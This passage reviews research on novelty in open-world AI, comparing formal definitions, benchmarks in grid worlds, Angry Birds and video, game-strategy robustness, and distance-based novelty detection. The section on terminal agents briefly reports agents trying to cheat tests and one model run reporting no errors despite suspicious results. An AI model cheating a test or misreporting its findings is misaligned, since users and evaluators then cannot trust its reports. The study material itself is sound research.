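| Rewards | Standing trees earn points and pogo sticks earn none | No | No | No |

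The chest is unanimous novelty if the agent signals it and ignored novelty if it doesn't. The CartPole measure misses the chest because copying the new readings into the old world copies the chest too. Both worlds then develop in the same way, at least until the agent opens the chest. A theory for this grid world would therefore need both measures, and could, for example, use the larger of the two dissimilarities.

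Neither covers the new action, jumping. The CartPole measure follows an agent that is optimal in the old world, and this agent never jumps. An agent that could save steps by jumping will still have positive regret, so regret arises even though there is no novelty under this measure. Removing an action is easier to handle because a researcher can describe it as a change in transitions that makes the action do nothing.

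The trader's new rule is an imperceptible novelty if the theory compares only current readings, but an observation novelty under the CartPole measure. The old agent first tries to trade at the tenth of its 13 steps, and nothing it senses before then can differ from the old world. Because the measure averages over the whole run, it still counts the world as novel from the first step. An evaluator who applied this strictly would penalize an agent for not reporting novelty during the first nine steps, when it could not have detected any.

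A change in the observation function, such as fog that shortens the sensor's beams, is an observation novelty when the readings differ enough from earlier ones. As with the delivery robot's new camera, it is also a world novelty if the world dissimilarity function counts its cause as a difference. Otherwise, it is a faux novelty.

### When the reward changes

If standing trees start earning points and pogo sticks stop earning them, an agent that keeps cutting trees down does badly, even though no cell, object or recipe has changed. The framework has trouble with this case because its dissimilarity functions are defined for a fixed task. Boult and colleagues write the task as a subscript on each function and say that dissimilarity "depends strongly on the task".

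If the researcher keeps the old task's function, the current state still matches one in the record. The new task's function may give more weight to trees, but it still returns zero because it compares the current state with an identical one. The change therefore doesn't count as novelty, although DARPA's announcement of SAIL-ON used a changed goal in chess as one of its examples.

One repair is to add the current goal to the world state, as CartPole does with gravity, and define the task as pursuing whatever goal the state contains. This is compatible with Boult and colleagues' framework, which allows a task to include a set of objectives. A world dissimilarity function can then measure a change in goal, but the researcher must decide in advance which goals are possible and how much they differ.

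The repair also requires deciding what the agent can sense. If the agent receives its reward as part of its readings, the new reward can be an observation novelty. If only the evaluator sees the reward, the change is imperceptible to the agent. World regret is then high and observation regret low, so the new goal is formally a nuisance novelty. This classification is useful because the evaluator should not blame the agent for pursuing the old goal when it was never told that the goal had changed.

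### Theories that start from the environment

Other researchers describe the change directly, without referring to what an agent has encountered. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, divides an environment into four parts. Its main example is an underwater vehicle that moves from coastal waters into an unfamiliar region.

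| Part of the environment | What it covers | Example of a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Space and time | The extent of the space, and quantities that vary across it | Viscosity starts to vary from place to place |
| Structures | Kinds of objects, and what agents believe | A new species appears |
| Processes | Physical change, effects of actions, and perception | A blind spot develops |
| Constraints | Natural laws, goals and social norms | Collecting samples gets a different priority |

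Langley's list includes changed goals and changed perception. He offers no formalism, though he writes that a full theory of novelty would need one. He does derive testable hypotheses. For example, he expects a global change, such as thicker water everywhere, to hurt an agent more than a local one, but he also expects faster recovery, because the agent meets the change everywhere and so collects more data about it.

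Goel and colleagues define the grid world as a list of seven parts: the grid, the entities in it, the crafting recipes, the states, the actions, the transition function and the cost of each action. A transformation is a function that maps an environment, E, to another, E'. It can alter any part except the set of states, which changes only as a result of changes to the others. Researchers can also chain transformations. The list doesn't include the goal or the sensors, so a transformation can raise the total action cost of the pogo-stick task but can't replace it with another task.

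They use "novelty" only for the relation between a transformation and an agent. Flipping the grid is a novelty for an agent that memorized the layout, but may not be for one that steers by its beams. As in the neurosymbolic framework by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, novelty depends on the agent's experience and knowledge, but here a transformation is novel if the agent lacks either one.

They tested four agents on five transformations. Two agents combined a planner with learning and started to learn only when an action in their plan failed. The other two relied on learning alone and carried over what they had learned in the old environment. One agent of each type had a module that rewards curiosity. All four solved the original task every time. The table shows averages over 10 runs for the two agents without the curiosity module.

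| Change | Immediate fall in success rate, planner / learner (percentage points) | Steps needed to adapt, planner / learner |
|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe | 69 / 100 | 68,160 / 114,240 |
| Trader requires one cell of distance | 50 / 94 | 96,480 / 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 41 / 100 | 66,400 / 701,760 |
| The crafting table is on fire | 100 / 100 | 252,000 / 127,200 |

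The paper concludes that the planning agents adapted faster to every novelty, but the last row contradicts this. When the table was on fire, the learner without the curiosity module needed about half as many steps as the planner.

The fifth transformation was the chest. Goel and colleagues enter a dash for the planning agents, explaining that the chest is not a novelty for them because no action fails and so they don't adapt. This departs from the paper's own definition, since these agents had never encountered such a chest. Boult and colleagues' term fits better, because the planner ignores a novelty that could have saved it most of its work.

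Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, proposes treating novelty as an intervention on a causal model. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and an intervention replaces part of the model. Clary uses a relational causal model, which also describes relations between objects, such as which agent faces which tree, and defines a novelty as the replacement of any value or set in the old world's model.

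A causal model can indicate which old knowledge still holds after the rules change. If an intervention makes trees break only with an axe but does not affect platinum, an agent can keep its old estimate of how well a pickaxe breaks platinum. Clary proposes to work out the conditions under which such estimates carry over. The paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis and reports no results on this question.

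### A push budget for CartPole

Molineaux and colleagues supply the kind of formalism that Langley asked for. They want to define novelty in a way that lets evaluators compare different agents on the same novelty. Their Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL) builds on the Planning Domain Definition Language, which AI planners have long used to describe problems. A T-SAL environment consists of a domain and a scenario generator. The domain contains the dynamics, meaning the types of objects, their properties, the actions, and the events and processes that happen on their own. The scenario generator draws the starting state at random and contains a formula for scoring performance.

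Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations, which change the domain, for example by adding an action or changing how often an event occurs. They also define six T-transformations, which change the scenario generator. The letters come from Geraint Wiggins's theory of creativity, which distinguishes rules that constrain a space (R) from rules for traversing it (T).

One of their examples gives the CartPole agent a limited budget for pushing. In the original domain, an agent may push a cart if it controls that cart, and the push raises the cart's velocity by the agent's force. The novelty consists of four transformations, which T-SAL applies in order, each to the result of the one before:

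| Step | T-SAL operation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADDFUNCTION | Creates the push budget, a new property that assigns a number to each agent |
| 2 | ADDPRECONDITION | Allows a push only if the remaining budget exceeds its force |
| 3 | ADDACTIONEFFECT | Subtracts the force from the budget after each push |
| 4 | ADDFLUENTGENERATOR | Gives every agent a budget of 100 at the start |

Steps 1 to 3 are R-transformations, and step 4 is a T-transformation. In a simplified notation, they change the push as follows:

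```
before:  push(agent, cart)
           requires   controls(agent, cart)
           effect     velocity(cart) rises by force(agent)

after:   push(agent, cart)
           requires   controls(agent, cart)
                      budget(agent) > force(agent)
           effect     velocity(cart) rises by force(agent)
                      budget(agent) falls by force(agent)
```

With a force of 1, the agent can push 99 times. It can't make a hundredth push because the remaining budget is 1, and the budget must exceed the force. At one push every 0.02 seconds, the budget lasts just under two seconds. The paper's rules also require a fifth transformation in the sequence, because a legal environment must have a default value for every property.

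A single T-transformation can change the reward by replacing the scoring formula. In one example, the new formula rewards an agent for lasting as long as possible without winning or losing. Molineaux and colleagues also use T-SAL to write formal tests for the eight levels on SAIL-ON's list of novelty types. The push budget, their example of a novelty in actions, fails the test as printed because the tested agent can itself push.

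T-SAL can't describe what an agent observes. Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a robot that loses its GPS signal. Boult and colleagues' framework can describe the lost signal but has difficulty describing a new goal.

T-SAL also does not measure how large a novelty is. Any difference between two environments counts, so raising gravity from 9.8 to 9.8001 is as much a novelty as doubling it. Adding a type of object that never appears is also a novelty. Descriptions of the same environment can vary by author. One may write gravity as a property, while another may build it into the equation for a falling pole. Molineaux and colleagues report that such choices have changed which category a novelty falls into. The choice of description therefore matters in T-SAL, much as the choice of dissimilarity function matters in the other framework.

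### The argument that constructive theories are incomplete

Boult and colleagues call their framework implicit because it tests whether a given state is novel and doesn't need a way to produce novelties. They compare it to defining a shape by an equation. One can check whether a point lies on the circle x² + y² = 1 without having a procedure for drawing it. Theories such as T-SAL are constructive, since they generate novelties by transforming an environment. Boult and colleagues contend that every constructive theory must be incomplete, and cite Langley as their example of one. They give the argument in a single sentence, which breaks down as follows:

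1. A constructive theory starts from defined worlds and states.
2. It adds a set of transformations that is enumerable, meaning that one could list them one by one, even if the list never ends.
3. Everything that the transformations can produce from those worlds is therefore fixed in advance, so it forms a closed world.
4. An open world can contain novelties outside any closed world.
5. A constructive theory therefore leaves some novelties out.

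The paper doesn't state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Molineaux and colleagues claim that T-SAL is the first framework to provide infinitely many novelties without experts designing each one by hand. This is plausible, since the push budget alone could be 100, 101, 102 and so on. But it doesn't answer the argument, because an infinite list can still leave things out, just as the even numbers omit every odd one. For example, no sequence of T-SAL transformations, however long, removes a robot's GPS.

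The second premise is weaker. A constructive theory can include a transformation such as "add x to gravity", where x is any real number, even though nobody can list every possible result. Clary's replacement of "any value" is one example, and T-SAL's random generators can also draw from a continuous range. Even a theory restricted to a list may miss nothing important. If it includes every gravity from 9 to 12 in steps of 0.1, no value in between is more than 0.05 from a listed one. Under a novelty threshold of 0.1, the missing worlds would therefore count as familiar versions of the listed ones.

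The third premise applies to implicit theories too. Boult and colleagues' dissimilarity functions compare members of the world space, which the researcher fixes beforehand as the set of allowed world states. The functions don't apply to anything outside that space, so it is neither novel nor familiar. If the world space is finite, as the framework permits, anyone who can run the novelty test can generate every novelty by testing each member and keeping those that pass, so the implicit theory is also constructive. The same is true for an infinite world space if someone can list its members and a computer can run the test. The two kinds of theory differ only when one of these conditions fails, for example when only an oracle can apply the test.

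Implicit theories have the advantage that they can judge a state without any account of how it came about. If the world state records temperature, a burning crafting table can be novel even though nobody foresaw a fire. In T-SAL, somebody has to write the event or starting condition that sets the table alight. An implicit theory is therefore less demanding, but it is still incomplete, because somebody had to think of recording temperature. Boult and colleagues concede that a constructive model can be consistent with their definition, and the two approaches are better described as compatible. An evaluator could use T-SAL to produce changed environments and the implicit definitions to determine which are novel for a given agent.

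### Fixed strategies in changed games

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measured how agents that can't adapt perform when the rules change. They used two-player poker and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. They note that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, but they scored it by the share of games each player won, and the two shares add up to 1.

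If both players cooperate, each gets a payoff R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The normal values were T = 10, R = 6, P = 1 and S = 0. In the experiment, 30 strategies from an existing library played each other in pairs for 100 rounds, once with the normal payoffs and again with each of 20 altered sets. The impact of a novelty is the average absolute change in score over all pairings.

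Across the 20 novelties, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies differed significantly from normal at the 99% level, and those of one more did at the 95% level. Scores varied most for the strategies that always cooperate or always defect, with averages from about 0.35 to 0.65. They hardly varied for tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that a strategy's logic largely determines how robust it is.

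Much of this has a simpler explanation. Players who make the same move get the same payoff, so a round has a winner only when their moves differ, and the winner then depends on whether T or S is larger.

| Payoffs | Number of novelties | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|
| T greater than S, as normal | 7 | Minimal for the three that the text names |
| T equal to S | 6 | Moderate for the four that the text names |
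| S greater than T | 7 | High for all seven |

A strategy that reacts only to past moves and normally scores 0.7 still scores 0.7 in the top row, but 0.5 in the middle row and 0.3 in the bottom row. Tit-for-tat can lose at most one more round than it wins against any opponent, so its score stays near 0.5 whatever the payoffs. This robustness comes from the scoring as much as from the strategy.

The scoring also hides large changes. In one novelty, players who make the same move get 60 each, and players who make different moves get 20,000 each. Every strategy scores 0.5 because both players always receive the same amount, so neither wins. Kejriwal and colleagues instead explain the score by saying that the choice of move no longer affects the payoff, but two agents that learned to make opposite moves would earn over 300 times as much as two that always matched. A researcher who used regret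 based on each player's own payoff would count this as one of the novelties most worth learning about.

The poker experiment used 10 strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pairing, and scored players by their share of the money. Impacts were smaller. The largest, about 0.09, came from making players swap hands before the showdown. The next largest, about 0.07, came from limiting players to betting everything or folding after the first three shared cards. Shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the ranking of cards and removing all cards below 10 had less effect.

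A player that acted at random had the highest average "robustness", which the paper attributes to its having no pattern for a rule change to disrupt. But this measure is the average score after the rule change, not how much the score changed, so it also favors agents that were already winning. Under normal rules, one of the more elaborate strategies kept only 24% of the money against the random player.

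## Detecting, characterizing and accommodating novelty

The strategies that Kejriwal and colleagues tested in poker and the Prisoner's Dilemma kept playing the same way even when the rules changed. To respond to such changes, an agent has to notice that something is novel (detection), work out what is novel about it (characterization), and change its behavior to deal with it (accommodation).

Each stage corresponds to a part of Boult and colleagues' framework. When the delivery robot meets its first snowdrift, it detects novelty if its internal state enters N, in this case "unfamiliar". It characterizes the novelty by estimating what has changed and how much regret the change causes, for example that a soft obstacle blocks the sidewalk and that driving on as usual would leave the robot stuck. It accommodates the novelty by changing its state recognition function f_t so that it steers around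 snowdrifts and its regret falls.

Scheirer treats estimating regret as part of characterization, but Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, limit characterization to identifying the kind of novelty (an object, a property, a relation or an event) and determine during accommodation whether it helps, harms or doesn't matter.

Evaluators can measure accommodation without knowing the best possible agent. If L is the average loss in the changed world, the best agent's loss cancels:

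```
regret before - regret after
   = (L(old f) - L(best)) - (L(new f) - L(best))
   = L(old f) - L(new f)
```

A rise in the success rate therefore shows that regret fell. The best agent is needed only to calculate how much regret remains.

### Scoring the stages

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test built on the video game Angry Birds, follows the standard SAIL-ON procedure. Each trial begins with normal tasks, switches to novel ones at a random point and continues with those until the end. Its two detection measures come from SAIL-ON, and it adds two for accommodation.

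| Measure | Stage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | Detection | Share of trials in which the agent reports novelty after the switch and never before it |
| Detection delay | Detection | Average number of novel tasks up to and including the first report, in correctly detected trials |
| Asymptotic performance | Accommodation | Pass rate over the last m novel tasks |
| Area under the success curve | Accommodation | Pass rate over all novel tasks |

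The last measure penalizes slow adaptation, unlike the one above it. The printed formula for asymptotic performance sums over m + 1 tasks but divides by m, so with m = 2 a perfect agent would score 1.5. The sum should start one task later.

The share of correct detections and the average delay need to be read together, because the delay leaves out every trial the agent got wrong. In the Angry Birds test, Pig Shooter had the shortest average delay of the agents but also the lowest share of correct detections. The share alone is easy to game. The trials for agents had between 1 and 40 normal tasks, followed by 40 novel ones, so an agent that always reported novelty at the 41st task, regardless of what it observed, would score 100%, with no false alarms or misses. Only its delay, about 20 tasks on average if the switch points are evenly spread, would show that it wasn't detecting anything.

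None of the four measures covers characterization. Muhammad and colleagues' outside evaluators also scored only detection and the share of tasks completed. An agent could get full marks under either scheme without describing what had changed.

### Learning new activities from video

For programs that only perceive, characterization is easier to score, because it amounts to sorting unknown inputs into the right groups. Prijatelj and colleagues scored it this way in their 2022 work on human activities, with a test built from Kinetics, a series of video collections that grew from 400 to 700 activities. The program starts with 409 activities according to the paper's table, or 407 according to its text. It then receives ten more batches of clips, each mixing known activities with 14 to 46 new ones, bringing the total to 718 activities.

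The program handles each batch in four steps:

1. **Extract features.** A neural network, either X3D or TimeSformer, turns each clip into a list of numbers. The team trained it on the first batch and never changed it afterwards.
2. **Detect.** A classifier assigns the clip to a known activity, or to "unknown" if its score falls below a threshold. The team set the threshold on held-out clips of known activities, with an accepted error of 10%.
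3. **Cluster.** The program groups the unknown clips by their features, and each group is a candidate for a new activity.
4. **Learn.** The program ranks the clips it would most like to have labelled. The evaluator returns labels for none, half or all of them, and the program adds the new activities to its list.

The team tested two classifiers. The simpler one adds a single trained layer to the features and skips the third step. The other models each activity as a set of Gaussian distributions in feature space and models the unknown clips the same way, so it can propose new activities without any labels. The team also tried the Extreme Value Machine, which Rudd and colleagues had designed for open worlds, but dropped it because it did worse than the simpler classifier on the first batch and had memory and speed problems.

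Novelty detection was poor, but accuracy made it look better. In the first new batch, 16,082 of the 19,245 training clips show known activities, so a program that always answers "known" is right 84% of the time. In the sixth batch it would be right 95% of the time. The cloud-based classifier answered "known" almost every time when it received all the labels. The team therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient and normalized mutual information, which stay low for a program that nearly always gives the same answer. Scheirer, a member of the team, has since listed the Matthews coefficient among the measures that have proven inadequate for open-world learning because they cover only classification.

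The paper also scores how quickly a program reports novelty. Suppose a batch of 100 clips contains 20 novel ones, including the first, and the program first reports novelty ten clips later, by which time it has received three novel ones. It has then received 10% of the clips and 15% of the novel ones, and its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.12. Lower scores are better. The cloud-based classifier without labels reacted fastest, possibly because it tended to call clips unknown.

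For characterization, the team used mutual information, which is 1 if the program's groups match the true activities perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Most scores were below 0.1. The best scores came from the cloud-based classifier without labels, which never got above 0.4.

Accommodation was weak even when people detected and characterized the novelty for the program. With every label supplied, performance still fell as new activities arrived, and the simple classifier did only slightly better with all the labels than with none. Prijatelj and colleagues attribute this to the features, which stayed frozen because accommodation changed only the last part of f_t. A network trained to separate the first 400 or so activities may discard the information that distinguishes later ones, and relabelling cannot restore it.

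### A fence around the crafting table

Muhammad and colleagues' agent acts as well as perceives. It works in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. Its goal is to make a pogo stick, the same goal as the agents in Goel and colleagues' grid world. It stores its knowledge as logical facts and rules, such as "bedrock is unbreakable", from which a planner produces a sequence of actions.

The paper ties novelty to what the agent can recall or derive, as Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues later did. Things the agent could derive only with an unrealistic amount of time also count as novel.

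After each action, the agent adds the effects it expects to its knowledge and then senses the whole environment to check them. In one experiment, a fence appeared around the crafting table as soon as the agent had all its ingredients:

1. The agent expected air next to the table and sensed a fence. The mismatch is the detection, and the agent reports it.
2. No fact in its knowledge mentioned fences, so it recorded the fence as a new material. Its rules treat any material as breakable unless they list it as unbreakable, so it concluded that it could break the fence.
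3. It replaced the outdated facts, made a new plan that included breaking through, and finished the pogo stick.

The program's code stays the same and only its stored facts change. One can count these facts as part of the internal state s_t or of f_t, and the choice doesn't matter for accommodation as long as the same observation now leads to a better action. The agent can also make a change provisionally. It stores facts on three levels, for the current attempt, for repeated attempts at the same task, and for all tasks, and can move a change up a level once it has worked.

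The team also tested an agent that expected the fence from the start. Over 50 trials in the fenced world, it needed an average of 94.8 steps, compared with 90.4 for the agent that did not expect the fence. Muhammad and colleagues suspect that the extra knowledge made the planning problem harder and the plans worse.

A team at the University of Texas at Dallas, which knew nothing about the agent's design, then devised 180 novel scenarios. In each trial the agent had to make a pogo stick 1,000 times, and the novelty was present from a random point onwards. The ranges cover three levels of difficulty.

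| | New kind of object | Changed property of a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Reported novelties that were real (precision) | 100% | 100% |
| Novelties the agent reported (recall) | 90% to 100% | 64% to 68% |
| Tasks completed despite the novelty | 77% to 91% | 76% to 85% |

The agent missed about a third of the changed properties because it had no expectations about them. For instance, when the evaluators changed the material of the boundary walls, the agent's knowledge didn't cover what the walls were made of. Such a change is an ignored novelty, and the agent still completed nearly as many tasks as it did with new objects.

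The paper reports that the agent completed 56% of tasks overall, but no weighted average of figures between 76% and 91% can be that low, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The combined detection score, the mean of precision and recall, was 92.3%. Its spread is exactly half that of recall, which implies that the evaluators counted trials without any report as 100% precise, a rule that would give a score of 50% to an agent that never reports anything.

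### Whether the stages have to come in this order

In Scheirer's template, agents that act sense their environment, detect novelty, characterize it and revise their plan. For perceptual programs, the template goes from features to detection, clustering and incremental learning, but neither order is logically necessary.

An agent can cope with novelty without detecting it, as in the examples of the boundary walls and the CartPole agent that balanced the pole under the wrong gravity. Detection also doesn't necessarily help an agent. The simple video classifier without labels flagged unknown clips through ten batches and was unchanged at the end. Scheirer calls detection "not inherently useful by itself", despite the hundreds of papers about it.

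Accommodation doesn't always need characterization. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* pairs every characterization with a response, but includes a default response for when characterization fails. For example, a self-driving car that can't identify an object on the road slows down, which lowers regret even though the object remains uncharacterized.

An agent often has to act before it has finished characterizing a novelty. Any estimate of regret it makes beforehand is a guess that the action tests. In Muhammad and colleagues' example, if the fence had been unbreakable, the agent would have found out when it tried to break it and would have reported a second novelty. They propose making such tests deliberate, so that characterization and accommodation alternate. The agent would temporarily add a guess to its knowledge, pursue a goal that should succeed only if the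 guess is right, and then keep or discard the guess. The time this takes could make the agent fail the current task, but the result would be useful if the agent repeats the task or meets the novelty again.

### Angry Birds with inverted gravity

Gamage and colleagues' experiment shows how much it helps agents when evaluators tell them that novelty is present. It uses Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The team cites SAIL-ON's violated assumptions, Langley's transformations and Boult and colleagues' framework, but doesn't adopt one formal definition of novelty. They built one novelty for each of the eight levels in SAIL-ON's hierarchy and applied each to five physical situations, such as rolling or falling objects, which makes 40 combinations. They also required that no solution avoid the novelty and that the solution to a novel task differ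 from the normal one.

This last requirement makes detection trivial in principle, since an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. Every novel task also has a solution, so an agent with full knowledge would pass them all, and any agent's failure rate therefore equals its world regret.

The 47 human participants were not experienced players. They detected the novelty correctly in 96% of trials, in 1.07 tasks on average. The team also tested 11 agents, seven of which could learn or came from learning methods. The evaluators told these seven when the novelty began. One of them was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate how good each shot is. The table compares the humans' pass rates over the last half of the novel tasks with those of three versions of this network. One version stopped learning after training on normal tasks, one continued to learn, and one had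 an added component for adapting to novelty.

| Novelty | Humans | Fixed | Continued to learn | Adaptation component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig or block has a new color | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| An existing updraft is stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Round wooden objects are magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| Slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
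| Gravity is inverted | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| The updraft now pushes down | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| A storm follows the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

All three versions had perfect information about when the novelty began, but the fixed one didn't use it. It still passed 65% of tasks when only a color changed, since the change hardly affected its shots. The component helped most with the fan and the magnets, but failed when gravity was inverted or the slingshot moved. The agents relied on a supplied program that calculates the birds' flight under normal conditions, and the component couldn't change that program. As with the frozen video features, the error was in a part of f_t that accommodation didn't change.

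An agent called Naive Adapt uses trial and error without characterizing the novelty. After the switch, it tries combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one works, then repeats that combination until it fails. It passed 33% of the late tasks with magnetic objects, more than the continually learning network, but made no progress when different tasks in a trial needed different solutions.

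The comparison with humans is uneven. A human trial had only four novel tasks, so the human figures cover the last two, while the agents' figures cover the last 20 of 40. This favors the agents, which had ten times as much practice. Gamage and colleagues note that even with the magnets, where the adaptive agents eventually outperformed humans, the agents were still below the human level after the same number of tasks. Humans, however, start with a lifetime's experience of wind and magnets.

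Some participants also accommodated a novelty without detecting it. When the stronger updraft required only a slight change of aim, how well participants adapted did not depend on whether they had reported a novelty. The team suspects the effect was too subtle to perceive.

### When the software changes

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) measures characterization more directly in terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands. It defines environmental novelty as a change that breaks an assumption a successful run depended on, but keeps the task and the test of success the same. For example, an agent may save its results to a folder it assumes is writable, and the novelty makes that folder read-only.

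This definition resembles DARPA's but specifies that the relevant assumptions are those behind a recorded run. It doesn't depend on past experience, so a read-only folder can count as novel to a model whose training text described thousands of them. A change counts only if it makes the old solution fail, which excludes harmless changes.

To produce such changes, Singh and colleagues built a pipeline called AGNI from copies of the language model GPT-5.5. It runs each task eight times, lists the assumptions behind the runs, and writes changes that each break one of those assumptions. It keeps a change only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. It also rejects a change if GPT-5.5 tries to cheat the test in any of these attempts. The pipeline produced 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections.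 Seven models attempted each task five times, without being told of the change. The table shows the pass rates on the largest set, 140 pairs from the Endless Terminals collection.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
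| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Performance on the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well a model adapted to the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored 12 points below it on the altered ones. On the other two collections, scores dropped by an average of 26.0 and 16.5 points.

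Singh and colleagues then added a description of the change to the instructions, with no advice on how to deal with it. The description did the detection and most of the characterization for the agent, and adding it recovered 71.7% of the drop on average. The rest of the drop reflects a failure to act well on correct information. These models clearly benefited from advance knowledge, unlike Muhammad and colleagues' planner, which took more steps when it expected the fence.

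To find out where the undisclosed runs failed, the team had GPT-5.5 label each step. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 differed mostly in what they did after detecting a change. They recognized that something had changed about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

In one altered task, the agent had to count error messages in log files whose text encoding had changed, so ordinary searches found nothing. One run of GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but repeated the search and reported that there were no errors. A run of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly. A full diagnosis isn't always necessary. When an invisible character in a script's first line kept the script from starting, GPT-5.4-mini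 never found the character, but it launched the script another way and passed.

In this study, GPT-5.5 wrote the changes, decided which to keep, judged the runs and competed as one of the seven models. Its results benefit from the study altering only tasks it had solved at least once, but suffer because the changes target assumptions from its own runs. The other models encountered the changed component in at least 90.7% of their attempts, so the changes were not relevant only to GPT-5.5. The team sampled tasks to cover a range of difficulties, which affects the size of the performance drops, so the drops do not estimate how often real software updates cause agents to fail.

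Training on altered tasks helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, solve them. Ordinary reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised its pass rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half raised the pass rate on new altered tasks to 29.5% and slightly improved results on original ones. Requiring the model to label each action as inspecting, diagnosing, revising, verifying or executing, during both training and testing, raised the pass rate on altered tasks to 37.9%. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels added at most one point, and one version lowered the result to 25.1%.

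## Measuring dissimilarity in learned representations

Boult and colleagues leave the choice of dissimilarity function to the researcher. For CartPole they could build one by hand from the physics, but there are no equations for how a raccoon differs from a dog. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, because a small camera movement changes nearly every pixel while the animal stays the same. Researchers instead run each photograph through a trained neural network, called an encoder, and compare the features it produces. Dissimilarity is then distance in feature space, and the novelty threshold is a cut-off on that distance.

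### Distances to examples and to classes

One option is to store the features of all the training examples and measure how far a new input lies from the closest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each list of features to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size, and then compute

```
z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖
r_k(x) = ‖z - z_(k)‖
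```

where φ is the encoder, ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers and z_(k) is the k-th closest training example. An input counts as unknown if r_k exceeds a threshold. With k = 1, this is the same minimum as in the definition of observation novelty, so a single close match makes an input familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a network trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes (a collection called CIFAR-10), so a few odd training pictures can't make a region familiar on their own.

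The other common option compares the input with class averages. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is

```
M(x) = min over classes c of  (f(x) - μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) - μ_c)
```

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary within classes, pooled over all classes. A difference counts for less in directions where known examples vary a lot.

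This is also a density score: it estimates how probable an input is among the known data. If each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same spread, M equals minus twice the logarithm of the closest class's density at that input, plus a constant. Lee and colleagues argue that the features might have this shape because it leads to the softmax formula that classifiers already use. But other distributions lead to the same formula, so a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class in their network and found that they were not.

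### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces two features. The training data contain four dogs, at (-2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1), and four birds in the same pattern around (0, 10). The class averages are then (0, 0) and (0, 10). Within classes, the first feature has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 0.5, and they are uncorrelated. If an input differs from the closest average by a in the first feature and b in the second, then

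```
M = a²/2 + b²/0.5 = a²/2 + 2b²
```

The developers kept five pictures of known animals out of training. The table gives the scores of these pictures, then those of two that arrive later. The scores leave out the scaling to length 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| Picture | Features | Plain distance to class average | M | Distance to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out dog | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
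| Held-out dog | (-1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| Held-out bird | (0, 11.5) | 1.50 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Held-out bird | (3, 10.5) | 3.04 | 5.0 | 1.12 |
| Held-out dog | (4, -1) | 4.12 | 10.0 | 2.24 |
| New dog | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| Raccoon | (0, 3) | 3.00 | 18.0 | 2.00 |

To accept four of the five held-out pictures, the developers would set the thresholds at 3.04, 5.0 and 1.12. The new dog passes on all three scores. The raccoon fails on M and on the distance to the nearest example. It passes on plain distance, and no threshold on that score could separate it from the new dog.

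If the developers would rather accept all five held-out pictures, the thresholds rise to 4.12, 10.0 and 2.24. M still rejects the raccoon, but the nearest-example score now accepts it. The developers can't use the held-out pictures to decide which threshold is better, because all the pictures show known animals.

### What a threshold guarantees

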